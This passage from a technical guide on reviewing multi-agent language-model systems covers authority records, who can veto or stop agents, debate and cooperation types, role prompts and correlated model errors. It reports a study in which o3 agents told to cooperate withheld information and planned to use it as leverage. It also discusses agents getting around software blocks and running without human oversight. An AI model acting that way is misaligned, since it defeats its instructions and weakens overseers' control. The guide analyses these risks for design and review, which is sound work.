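Kim and colleagues' distinction between communication and coordination helps separate messages from authority. Communication is passing messages between agents, and coordination is the strategic direction of their activities. An orchestrator coordinates when it splits up a task and monitors progress, and a worker communicates with it by sending a finding. The two are harder to separate in a debate without an orchestrator, because the agents use the same messages to exchange information and steer the discussion.

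One of their experimental designs, called "independent", has every worker report to an aggregator, which joins the answers without comparing them. Another, called "centralized", has an orchestrator direct the workers over several rounds. Both look like stars when drawn without arrowheads. Adding arrowheads shows that the aggregator sends nothing back and so cannot instruct anyone, but it cannot show how much authority a hub with two-way links has.

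Older research on federations names several kinds of hub. According to Horling and Lesser, a translator acts as a go-between for agents that may not share a language. An embassy can also deny requests to communicate with its members. A broker accepts tasks, may split them up, and allocates them to members. A mediator keeps a representation of all the parties and may settle conflicts between them, while a monitor tracks what members are doing and can pass that information on. A single hub may combine several of these functions. None of the definitions includes the power to stop a member that has already begun to act.

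Kim and colleagues' four choices for an orchestrator can be read as a list of its possible powers:

- Aggregation is power over what reaches the user. An orchestrator that writes a summary can leave out a worker's warning.
- Override is the power to replace a worker's decision.
- Memory can be a source of power if only the orchestrator remembers earlier rounds, because it then controls what the workers know about them.
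- Termination is power over when the work ends, for example when the agents agree or the result reaches a quality threshold. If a developer wrote that condition into the program, the power belongs to the developer.

This list covers power over results better than power over actions. Suppose a worker sends a customer an e-mail with the wrong price and then reports back. An orchestrator that can override the worker can correct the price in the final report, but the customer already has the e-mail. To prevent this, the orchestrator would have to approve the e-mail before the worker sent it. The list also omits who can give an agent new tools and who can overrule the orchestrator.

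Authority may lie outside the main flow of messages. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical political institutions into multi-agent programs. Three of them, based on the Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol states, share a basic pattern, a chain of stages without review. But the Qin-Han version adds an observer that reads the record after each step and can insert a warning or force a decision. A diagram of only the handovers of work would show all three as chains and omit the observer, the most powerful agent in the Qin-Han version.

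### Händler's levels of control

Of the published schemes, the one in Händler's *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023) comes closest to addressing who is in control. It distinguishes three sources of decisions: rules written by the developers, the agents themselves, and the users. Händler uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which users can adjust the system, which is narrower than the usual meaning, that an AI system's behavior matches human intentions or values. "Autonomy" means the agents' freedom from the developers' rules, not from the users.

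| Level | Autonomy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents follow fixed rules | Developers build in the limits, and users cannot change them |
| 1 | Agents adapt within a framework set by the developers | Users can set conditions before a run |
| 2 | Agents organize themselves | Users can adjust the system during a run |

Händler applies both scales to 12 aspects of a system, such as how it splits up a goal, who does each part and which tools the agents use. Each aspect has nine possible combinations of levels, so there are 9 × 12 = 108 possible entries. Rating each aspect separately is better than giving the whole system a single label, because agents can control some aspects and not others. In MetaGPT, for instance, the agents have level 2 autonomy in splitting up the goal but level 0 in distributing the tasks, because a fixed procedure determines which role works next.

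Händler classified seven systems from 2023 by reading their documentation and code and trying them out. Of the 84 alignment ratings (12 aspects for each system), 72 are at level 0, 12 are at level 1 and none are at level 2. Users could sometimes choose an agent's role or tools in advance, but they could not adjust the plan during a run in any of the systems.

The ratings for tools are particularly relevant to safety. In five of the seven systems, the developers fixed which tools were available, but the agents decided freely how to use them. Risk in such a system depends heavily on which tools the developers included. An agent with free use of a calculator can do little damage, but the ratings would be the same if the tool were a company's payment system.

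Even this scheme does not record the power to stop an agent. Its alignment levels measure whether users can adjust the system, and refusing a step does not count as adjusting it. Auto-GPT asks the user to authorize each step unless the user turns on "continuous mode", yet it has the lowest alignment rating on all 12 aspects. HuggingGPT has the same ratings, though Händler mentions no such approval for it. He notes separately that users of some systems can approve or halt the next action.

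The ratings also depend on one researcher's judgment and are not always consistent. CAMEL's agents are rated at level 1 autonomy in managing their actions in the table, but at level 2 in the text. Händler adds that the alignment levels do not reflect how well a control works. A reviewer can ask about each aspect separately, as he does, but needs a more direct record of who can do what.

### Making an authority record

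An authority record lists the people and agents in a system and what each can make the others do. It should cover five subjects:

1. Instructions. For each agent, note who can give it instructions and whose instructions win if they conflict. A message that an agent may ignore belongs in the communication graph only.
2. Tool permissions. List what each agent can read, change, send or spend, and who can alter those permissions. If an agent can start other agents, also record which permissions the new agents receive.
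3. Veto. Record who can reject a plan or result, whether the rejection comes before the action, and what happens next.
4. Stopping. Record who can halt one agent and who can halt the whole system. Note whether this works during an action or only between steps, and whether unfinished work can be undone.
5. The human's place. Name the people who can instruct, approve or stop the agents, and check whether the system waits for them. Record any setting that lets the agents continue without approval.

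Human authority over the system is easy to neglect. Tran and colleagues list real-time operation "without the need for human oversight" among the key components of multi-agent systems. That may be an advantage when a quick response matters, but it leaves open whether a person can intervene.

The entry for a veto needs to include what happens after a rejection, which "the reviewer can reject plans" leaves out. Fei and colleagues classify two of their institutions, modeled on Tang China and the US federal government, as "gated pipelines" because both have stages that can reject a proposal. In the Tang version, a rejected proposal returns to the planner for revision, while in the US version, rejection ends the task.

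The effect of the veto depended heavily on the model. With Kimi K2.5, the Tang reviewer rejected proposals up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. With MiniMax M2.5, the same design averaged 5.9 steps and had the highest score of the eight designs tested.

The software also has an optional "loop guard", which forces approval after a set number of consecutive rejections. This keeps the work moving, but it means a veto can only delay approval. For a risky action, it would be safer to send the dispute to a person or end the task.

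Suppose a company uses a small multi-agent system to update its website. An orchestrator assigns work to a writer and a checker, and an employee is responsible for the site. The record might look like this:

| Subject | Entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The employee instructs the orchestrator, which instructs the writer and checker. The employee's instructions take priority. | Prompts |
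| Tool permissions | The writer can edit drafts but not the live site. Only the employee can change permissions. | Software |
| Veto | The checker can reject a draft. After three rejections, the draft goes to the employee. | Software, though the checker's judgment comes from a model |
| Stopping | The employee can halt all the agents between steps, but not during a tool call. | Software |
| Human's place | The employee must approve every publication and cannot turn this requirement off. | Software |

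The communication graph is a star if the writer and checker exchange messages only with the orchestrator. It would still be a star if the writer could publish directly and nobody could stop it.

As with the communication graph, the best evidence is the code, along with the permission settings of the agents' accounts. The reviewer should also test the entries in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. For example, they could instruct the writer to change the live site. If the writer attempts the change and the software blocks it, the limit has held, at least for that way of making the change. If the writer declines, the software's limit remains untested, and the writer might still attempt the change if the instruction were worded differently.

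### Authority in prompts and authority in software

An obvious objection to the whole exercise is that authority among language-model agents may be mostly fictional. A "manager" is often just a model whose prompt says that it is the manager. Zhao and colleagues observe that developers often create an organization by putting a role in each agent's starting context:

C_i(0) = Init(P_U, r_i)

Here C_i(0) is the information agent i has at the start, P_U is the user's request and r_i is the agent's role. The role is only more text for the model to read. A worker told to obey the manager may misunderstand the instruction, forget it during a long run, or follow a different one that it reads later. On this view, an arrow in the authority drawing represents a request, and a reviewer should not rely on it.

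The objection holds for authority that exists only in prompts, but some authority does not depend on the agents' consent. If the writer's account has no permission to change the live site, the writer cannot change it, whether or not it agrees with the rule.

The program of Fei and colleagues shows how the two kinds of authority fit together. Each agent has a prompt that describes its institutional role. Separately, the program determines the next stage with a fixed rule:

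next stage = T(current stage, decision)

When the Tang reviewer outputs "reject", the program returns the task to the planner. The planner cannot send its proposal to the ministries that would carry it out just by arguing that the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer therefore has real authority over the planner, apart from an override the designers provided. But the reviewer's decision is the output of a model following a prompt. Software can guarantee that a review takes place, but the review offers no protection if the model approves everything.

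Software can also check individual actions. Händler suggests interceptors, which monitor and control interactions as they happen, and contracts, which specify in a checkable form what an agent may do. A program could, for example, block any payment above $100 without using a model to assess whether it is reasonable. Such limits need to cover every way the agent could take the action. Blocking the payment tool achieves little if the agent can also reach the bank's website through a browser.

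Strict limits also have drawbacks. In one of Händler's examples, agents are free to plan their own work but have fixed access to outside resources, so they may make a plan that depends on a data source they cannot open and leave the task unfinished. A reviewer should check what agents do when the software blocks them, because asking a person for access is very different from trying to get around the block.

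A prompt is probably enough to set which agent drafts a paragraph first, since a mistake does little harm. If an agent could delete data, spend money or contact people outside the company, a reviewer should count its authority over those actions as limited only where software enforces the limit.

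## Naming how the agents interact: cooperation, debate and competition

Two agents can help each other, argue or compete, and a communication graph and an authority record don't show which they are doing. Several surveys have a category for this, under different names. One of the names, "communication paradigm", has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "communication paradigm"

Guo and colleagues use "paradigm" for the relationship between the agents, which can be cooperation, debate or competition. Yan and colleagues call that relationship the "communication goal" and use "paradigm" for the form in which information travels: message passing, speech act or blackboard. The sample messages below come from imaginary agents dealing with a slow website.

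| Term | Survey | Meaning | Sample message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Guo and colleagues | Agents share a goal and exchange information to reach it | "I'll check the network while you check the database." |
| Debate | Guo and colleagues | Agents defend their own views and criticize others' | "It can't be the database, because the delay starts before any query runs." |
| Competitive | Guo and colleagues | Agents pursue their own goals, which may conflict | "I'll fix it for $80, which is less than my rival charges." |
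| Message passing | Yan and colleagues | An agent sends information directly to one or more others | "To A2: the page took nine seconds to load." |
| Speech act | Yan and colleagues | An agent uses a message to make something happen | "Restart the server now." |
| Blackboard | Yan and colleagues | An agent posts information in a shared store for others to read | "Posted to the shared log: the page took nine seconds to load." |

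One system can have a label from each survey. For example, an agent can send the competitive offer of $80 directly to the customer's agent or post it on a shared board.

Yan and colleagues' three paradigms also overlap. Message passing and blackboard are routes for a message, while a speech act is something the message does, so "restart the server now" is a speech act by either route. Yan and colleagues apply both the message-passing and speech-act labels to ChatDev and to the debates of Du and colleagues. They also note that older agent languages treated "inform" as a speech act, alongside "request" and "propose". By that standard a plain report is a speech act, so almost every system would need the label.

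The survey does not apply these labels consistently either. Its text presents GameChat, a navigation system, as an example of message passing, but its table lists GameChat only under speech act. The text presents MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system, as an example of a blackboard, but the table lists it only under message passing. To find out whether one agent's message can trigger another's action, a reviewer should look at the prompts and the authority record instead of these labels.

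In *Exchange-of-Thought* (2023), a communication paradigm is a fixed communication graph. The paper has four, called memory, report, relay and debate, and it counts the messages that n agents receive in a round, including each agent's own previous output:

| Paradigm | Shape | Messages | With 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Full mesh | n² | 49 |
| Report | Star | 3n − 2 | 19 |
| Relay | Ring | 2n | 14 |
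| Debate | Binary tree | 7(n − 1)/2 | 21 |

A reader can't tell from the word "debate" which agents receive whose messages. The word can refer to a tree, but in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* it refers to a full mesh, which *Exchange-of-Thought* would call "memory". *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, finds debates arranged as chains, rings, stars, trees and other graphs. Some are bipartite, meaning that the agents form two groups and mostly exchange messages with the other group. The survey lists one system, M-MAD, as both a star and bipartite, because pairs of opponents debate and another agent combines the results.

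### Where the surveys put debate

Guo and colleagues treat debate as its own category. Tran and colleagues classify it as competition, but add that competing agents can still serve a collective goal. Yan and colleagues divide cooperation into two kinds, direct cooperation and "cooperation through debate."

Each survey correctly describes a different aspect of debate. Guo and colleagues describe its form, in which agents defend and criticize answers. Tran and colleagues define competition by the agents' individual objectives, which usually come from their instructions, and debaters often have instructions to defend opposite sides. Yan and colleagues classify interactions by purpose, and the designer of a debate usually wants a more reliable answer.

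A system can take the form of a debate without making its agents compete. Du and colleagues use debate to get a more accurate answer, and their instructions are cooperative. They prompt each copy of the model to use the others' answers "as additional advice" and update its own. No copy has a side to defend, and none can win. Agent4Debate, by contrast, is designed to win competitive debates against people.

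Yan and colleagues seem to recognize such differences. Their tables list Du and colleagues' system under cooperation, Agent4Debate under competition, and TED, a debate system for detecting fake news, under mixed goals. A reader who knows only their definition of "cooperation through debate" would not expect debate systems to fall under three categories.

Guo and colleagues give six of their 31 entries more than one label, and the hidden-role games Werewolf and Avalon have all three. This is reasonable for Werewolf as a whole, since the werewolves cooperate with each other, compete with the villagers and argue in the public discussion. But the labels don't show which relationship holds between which players.

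A reviewer should therefore record three facts for each channel:

- **Form of the exchange.** Do the agents add to each other's work, criticize it or make rival offers? The log is the best evidence.
- **Instructions.** What should each agent try to achieve, and can both succeed? The answer is in the prompts.
- **Designer's aim.** What does the designer want from the exchange? This may be in the documentation, and the aggregation rule is often a clue. A vote on the answer suggests a different aim from a prize for the winner.

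### A debate with a judge

Tran and colleagues take their example of a judged debate from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). In the standard version, an affirmative debater answers a question and a negative debater responds. Each reads the whole debate so far before speaking. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and the debate ends if it has. If there is still no solution after three rounds, the judge picks an answer from the record.

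| | Between the debaters | Between the debaters and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Argument and rebuttal, in a fixed order | The debaters present answers and the judge evaluates them |
| Instructions | The negative side must disagree, but both sides have the objective of finding the correct answer | The judge must decide which side is correct |
| Designer's aim | To expose mistakes that one model would repeat | To select a correct answer and stop at the right time |

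The debaters are only partly rivals. They share a prompt stating that they need not fully agree, because the objective is to find the correct answer. Recording the instructions captures this, whereas Tran and colleagues' "competitive" label for the debaters' channel leaves it out.

Systems with the same survey label can also perform differently depending on their exact instructions. In translation experiments that varied how strongly the prompts demanded disagreement, some disagreement was necessary for good translations. Telling the agents to disagree on every point produced disagreement 98.8% of the time but did not give the best results.

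The researchers also chose tasks in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. One question is how many times a circle turns as it rolls around another circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is three, but the correct one is four. On 200 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26% alone and 37% with debate. Telling the second speaker to disagree helps most when the first tends to be wrong. When the first is right, the second has to argue for a mistake, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary questions.

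A judge told to decide which side is correct may not be impartial. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose the GPT-4 side in 136 of 200 debates when GPT-4 argued the negative and 120 when it argued the affirmative. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the judge's own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger model and may have given better answers. GPT-3.5 never judged a mixed debate, so the results don't rule this out.

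### Coopetition

Tran and colleagues describe a third type, coopetition, in which the same agents cooperate on some matters and compete on others. Negotiation is their clearest example. Suppose early delivery is worth $30 to a buyer and costs the seller $10. Both gain from early delivery at any surcharge between $10 and $30, so they have a reason to cooperate on the date. They still compete over the surcharge, since the buyer wants to pay less and the seller wants to receive more.

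In a judged debate, by contrast, the competition and the cooperation are between different pairs of agents. Yan and colleagues' "mixed" label can cover both arrangements, as well as groups whose alliances change during a run. "Coopetition" is more precise, but only if the reviewer also says what the agents cooperate on and what they compete over.

Tran and colleagues also apply the term "competition" to mixture-of-experts models, because the expert networks "compete" for selection. This stretches the term too far, since expert networks are not instructed to oppose one another and cannot exchange offers.

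### Rule-based, role-based and model-based strategies

Besides the type of each channel, Tran and colleagues record its strategy, meaning how the agents coordinate their work. They distinguish three:

- In a rule-based strategy, fixed rules control the interaction. For example, agents debate and then take a majority vote.
- In a role-based strategy, each agent handles a part of the goal that suits its expertise, as in MetaGPT.
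- In a model-based strategy, agents estimate what is probably true, including what others know or want, and act on those estimates. "Model" here means a model of the situation, not a language model. In the game Chameleon, for instance, agents infer each other's goals from incomplete information.

A system can combine these strategies. The survey classifies MetaGPT as role-based, but its roles follow written operating procedures, which are rules. One of the survey's model-based examples combines estimates of a person's goals with logical rules. The judged debate has three roles as well as rules that fix the speaking order and limit the debate to three rounds. If a debater also predicted its opponent's next argument and prepared a reply, the debate would use all three strategies.

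The strategies overlap because they serve different purposes. Rules limit what can happen next, roles divide the work, and a model of the situation helps an agent choose what to do. A reviewer can describe all three for the same channel instead of choosing one label.

In their survey, Tran and colleagues describe rule-based strategies as predictable and easy to debug, but this applies only to the parts that the rules control. A majority vote always selects the most common answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct or that the agents would give it again.

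### When agents don't behave as the label suggests

Even an accurate record of the agents' instructions doesn't show what they will pursue. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a setting where cooperation should have been easy. Ten instances of a model played 20 rounds. Each held some of 100 pieces of information and had two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. Agents could look up who held a piece and ask for it, and the holder could send it without penalty and keep a copy. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

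A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time:

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
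| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

When the program answered every request, o3 did nearly as well as possible, which shows that it could ask for information and submit its work. It still did badly when the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. The agents' private reasoning also suggested that o3 was holding information back. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39% of o3's reasoning passages, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Giving o3 a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece it shared nearly tripled its output.

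The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests in normal play, but its output fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests. Perhaps it coped badly with so many requests, which would be a different problem from unwillingness to share. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones. The method is still useful because a reviewer can automate one agent's side of a channel and check whether the other agent follows its instructions.

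Agents told to disagree in a debate may still make the same mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats debate as a way to make agents' errors less correlated, but assigning opposite sides doesn't give the debaters different knowledge. If two copies of one model both wrongly assume that a software library is secure, they may argue about its speed and never question its security.

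## Recording roles and how agents get them

Most agents get their instructions from a profile in their prompt. Surveys list the resulting roles, such as "product manager" and "engineer", and a reader can easily mistake the list for a team of independent specialists. A reviewer should check who wrote each profile and how the agents differ apart from the wording of their profiles.

### Three ways to write a profile

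Guo and colleagues distinguish three methods:

- **Pre-defined:** The system's designers write the profile, as they did for MetaGPT's architect and engineer. A reviewer can read these profiles before the system runs.
- **Model-generated:** A language model writes the profile. For example, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, had a model write 12 profiles, including a math expert and a safety monitor, in three lengths. A reviewer needs saved copies as well as the prompt that produced them, because the same prompt may give different profiles next time.
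- **Data-derived:** Developers build the profile from an existing dataset. Agent4Rec's simulated film viewers come from MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings. A reviewer can check whom the dataset covers and how the program turns a record into a prompt.

Of the survey's 31 entries, 29 use pre-defined profiles, and ten of those also use another method. The labels are also debatable. The survey lists Smallville as the only entry with purely model-generated profiles, but its designers wrote a paragraph about each agent's job and relationships. Recording who wrote each part of a profile is more accurate than choosing one method.

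### Four things called specialization

Two agents can be "specialized" in four different ways:

| What differs | Example | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions | One prompt asks for a plan, another for criticism | The prompts |
| Tools or permissions | Only the tester can run code | Tool settings and account permissions |
| Information | The reviewer sees the code but not the coder's reasoning | The code that assembles each prompt |
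| Underlying model | One model writes and another reviews | The configuration and the provider's logs |

Some systems have only the first kind. In one *Symphony-Coord* (2026) experiment, the five "agents" are five prompts for the same DeepSeek model. Each has its own list of capabilities, but none uses tools.

A prompt also can't give a model an ability it lacks. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, call a poor match between role and model "role-capability misalignment". Their software chooses each agent's prompt and model together. On five benchmarks, its team of mixed models scored about the same on average as the best team built entirely on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (70.4 against 69.8) and cost 85% less.

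Most multi-agent systems use one model throughout, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026). The researchers had a single agent play every role in turn within one conversation. In 11 of 12 comparisons using GPT-4o mini, the single agent scored no more than two points below the separate agents. In the other, on a question-answering test, it scored 3.7 points lower.

However, the single agent kept the whole conversation, so when it played the reviewer it could read everything it had written in earlier roles. Average scores may hide the harm from losing the separation between roles, especially if the errors that matter are rare.

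### What role prompts change

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of role prompts in a team. A Planner breaks a problem down, an Executor solves it, and a Reviewer decides whether to submit the answer. An evaluator that knows the correct answer marks each submission and gives a hint if it is wrong. The researchers replaced the role prompts by giving all three agents the same prompt, but kept the order of work, the message links and the limit of six cycles.

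On competition mathematics, the division of labor largely disappeared without role prompts. All three agents gave their own final answer in 85% to 98% of first cycles, depending on the model, compared with at most 12% with role prompts. But the accuracy of the first submitted answers was unchanged for Gemma 4, about the same for Llama 3.3, and five points higher without role prompts for gpt-oss.

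Role prompts made more difference after a wrong first answer. Gemma 4 teams with identical prompts later corrected 60.9% of these answers, while teams with role prompts corrected 22.2%. The main obstacle seems to have been the Reviewer, which often withheld approval, so the team got less feedback. In a follow-up on 400 problems, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, and the correction rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. This result depends on a reliable evaluator that the team can consult freely. A cautious reviewer is more useful when a submission is expensive or hard to undo.

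The experiment also shows that a change in agents' roles can easily hide a change in the information they receive. In another version, the identical prompts had no place for the evaluator's feedback, and Gemma 4 teams corrected only 5.1% of wrong first answers. Anyone comparing only that version with the original would conclude that role prompts quadrupled the correction rate.

Expert profiles for single models have mixed effects. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 71.6% without a profile to 68.0% with a short expert profile and 66.3% with a long one. But a safety-monitor profile raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning did better on reasoning, coding and science with almost any profile, even one for an unrelated subject, so the extra text may have helped them more than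 the supposed expertise. All these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The content of a role prompt can still matter. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that rewrites agents' role prompts during a run to pass on reasoning strategies from other agents. Accuracy fell on both models tested when the researchers turned off the rewriting. The rewriter was not given the problem or any answers, so it could not have improved the scores by leaking a solution.

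### The case for role labels

Role labels are worth keeping even when they don't improve accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, role prompts led the Planner to write a plan and the Executor to do the calculations. Without them, both agents mostly calculated the same quantities.

Labels also make logs easier to read. A developer with hundreds of messages to search can go straight to the Reviewer's to find out why a draft was late. The developer can also test whether an agent's behavior matches its label, since a "planner" that keeps writing final answers isn't working as intended.

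Software can enforce part of a role. When the researchers gave the Planner an output format with no field for an answer, it stopped giving final answers. But 8% to 17% of runs never finished, because agents kept producing output that violated the format.

### How often models make the same mistake

A second agent is most useful as a check if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. (A different Kim wrote the comparison of agent designs that includes mixed-model teams.) When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

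Using models from different companies helped only a little. With other factors held constant, sharing a developer raised agreement by about two points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong. In the most extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

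Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong answers tempt almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used a stricter measure on 38 models and ten benchmarks:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one is wrong. E is the rate expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models choose the same wrong answers. If A is 0.30 and E is 0.20, κ is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. A κ of zero means the two models give the same wrong answer no more often than expected.

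The researchers also measured how differently the models write by compressing pairs of models' responses together and measuring how much they shrank. Average κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

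Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### When the coder and the reviewer share a model

Two systems can use the same role names, coder and reviewer, and let through different numbers of faulty programs. Suppose the coder leaves a security fault in 10 of every 100 programs, and the reviewer misses 20% of faults in general. If the reviewer misses this coder's faults at the same rate, two faulty programs get through. If both agents run on the same model and the reviewer misses 80% of the faults that model tends to produce, eight get through.

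Models tend to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision models check answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

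When the models solved the questions again without seeing the original answer, they still repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Giving a reviewer less information may therefore not make its judgment independent if it uses the same model.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured the benefit of a checker as

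gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

If 60% of all answers are correct but 75% of the answers a model accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

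A different model is not automatically a better reviewer, though. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested two models on 116 programming tasks. The reviewer read the draft and wrote the final program, but could not run any code. The table shows how many final programs passed the tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
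| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by 13 points, so same-model review can be worthwhile. But when it reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts more than GPT-5.5 did, but the result was no better than having Claude write the program alone.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the texts found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

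A "reviewer" that runs on the same model as the coder should therefore count as a second look, not an independent check. It can still add independent evidence by using a tool, for example by running the program against tests. Jin and colleagues also got better results from the same model by having it check one specific detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative.

### Agents that create other agents

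Some systems create agents as needed during a run, so they have no list of roles beforehand. Guo and colleagues call this "dynamic generation" and classify it as a way for agents to adapt, not as a profiling method, so a reader who checks only the profile columns of their table will miss it. Only two of the 31 entries have this label, Social Simulacra and a public-health simulation, but orchestrators in recent programming tools routinely start their own workers.

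If a system creates agents while it runs, a reviewer can record the rules for creating them before the run and the agents it created afterward. The rules should cover who can create an agent, which models and tools it can have, how many agents can exist, and whether new agents can create others. The record of each agent should include its full starting prompt, since two agents may differ only in a name such as "security expert".

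The starting prompt may have several authors. Suppose a developer's template specifies the format of a report and an orchestrator adds the task, "find out why users can't log in". If the orchestrator also pastes in a customer's complaint, the customer has written part of the worker's prompt. If the orchestrator misunderstands the request, it may pass the same mistake to every worker, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that the answer is right.

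Profiles can also change after an agent starts, as in the system that rewrites role prompts. The log should then record each version and when it took effect.

### What to record for each agent

Five fields are enough for most systems. The example is a code reviewer in a small programming team.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The agent's name and its actual instructions | "Reviewer": finds faults in the draft and suggests corrections |
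| Model | The exact version and settings | Same model and settings as the coder |
| Tools | What the agent can use, read or change | Can run tests but not edit the code |
| Information seen | Everything the program puts in its prompt, and what it leaves out | The request, the draft and the test results, but not the coder's reasoning |
| Author of the profile | The person, model, dataset or agent behind each part | The developer wrote the template, and the orchestrator adds the task |

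The model field should separately record the model the developer requested and, if the provider reports it, the model that ran. Song could record only the requested model.

Comparing the entries for two agents shows what one can add to the other's work. The reviewer in the example uses the same model as the coder, so its best independent evidence is the test results. That evidence is weaker if the coder also wrote the tests, because the same misunderstanding could appear in both the program and the tests.

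## Checking whether surveys give the same system the same label

A reviewer without the time or access to examine a system's code may adopt the label a survey gives it. This is safe only if another survey would have given the same label. Papers disagree about ChatDev, which writes software in a fixed sequence of phases. Guo and colleagues call it layered, and Yan and colleagues call it hierarchical. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of malicious agents, calls it centralized. Tran and colleagues call it decentralized in their text and hierarchical in their summary table.

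### Twenty-six systems and their labels

The table covers 26 systems that have a structural label in at least two of seven sources. Five of the sources are surveys. The other two are research papers that label a few systems in passing: the one by Xie and colleagues, and Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, which presents a tool for comparing repeated runs of a system. (The lead author of *InconLens* is a different Yan.)

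Matching entries across the surveys takes some care, because most of the surveys cite systems by number and some rename them. ChatDev is reference 105 in one survey, 29 in another and 280 in a third. The debate method of Du and colleagues appears in one survey as "MDebate". A blank cell means the source gives the system no structural label.

| System | Guo and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Other papers |
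|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Layered | Hierarchical (text: decentralized) | Hierarchical | | Hierarchical | Centralized (Xie and colleagues) |
| MetaGPT | Layered, shared message pool | Decentralized | Team | Centralized | Hierarchical | Shared message pool (*InconLens*) |
| Debate of Du and colleagues | Decentralized | Decentralized and hierarchical | Flat | Decentralized | Decentralized | |
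| Generative Agents (Smallville) | Dash | Decentralized | Society | Decentralized | | Decentralized (Xie and colleagues) |
| CAMEL | | Hierarchical | | Hybrid (figure: decentralized) | Decentralized | Layered (Xie and colleagues) |
| MedAgents (panel of medical specialists) | Centralized and decentralized | Decentralized | Team | Decentralized | | |
| MAD (debate with a judge) | | Decentralized | | Decentralized | Decentralized | |
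| DyLAN (a ranker drops weak agents) | Layered | Hierarchical | | Hybrid | | |
| AutoAgents (generates its own agents) | | Decentralized | Team | | Mixed | |
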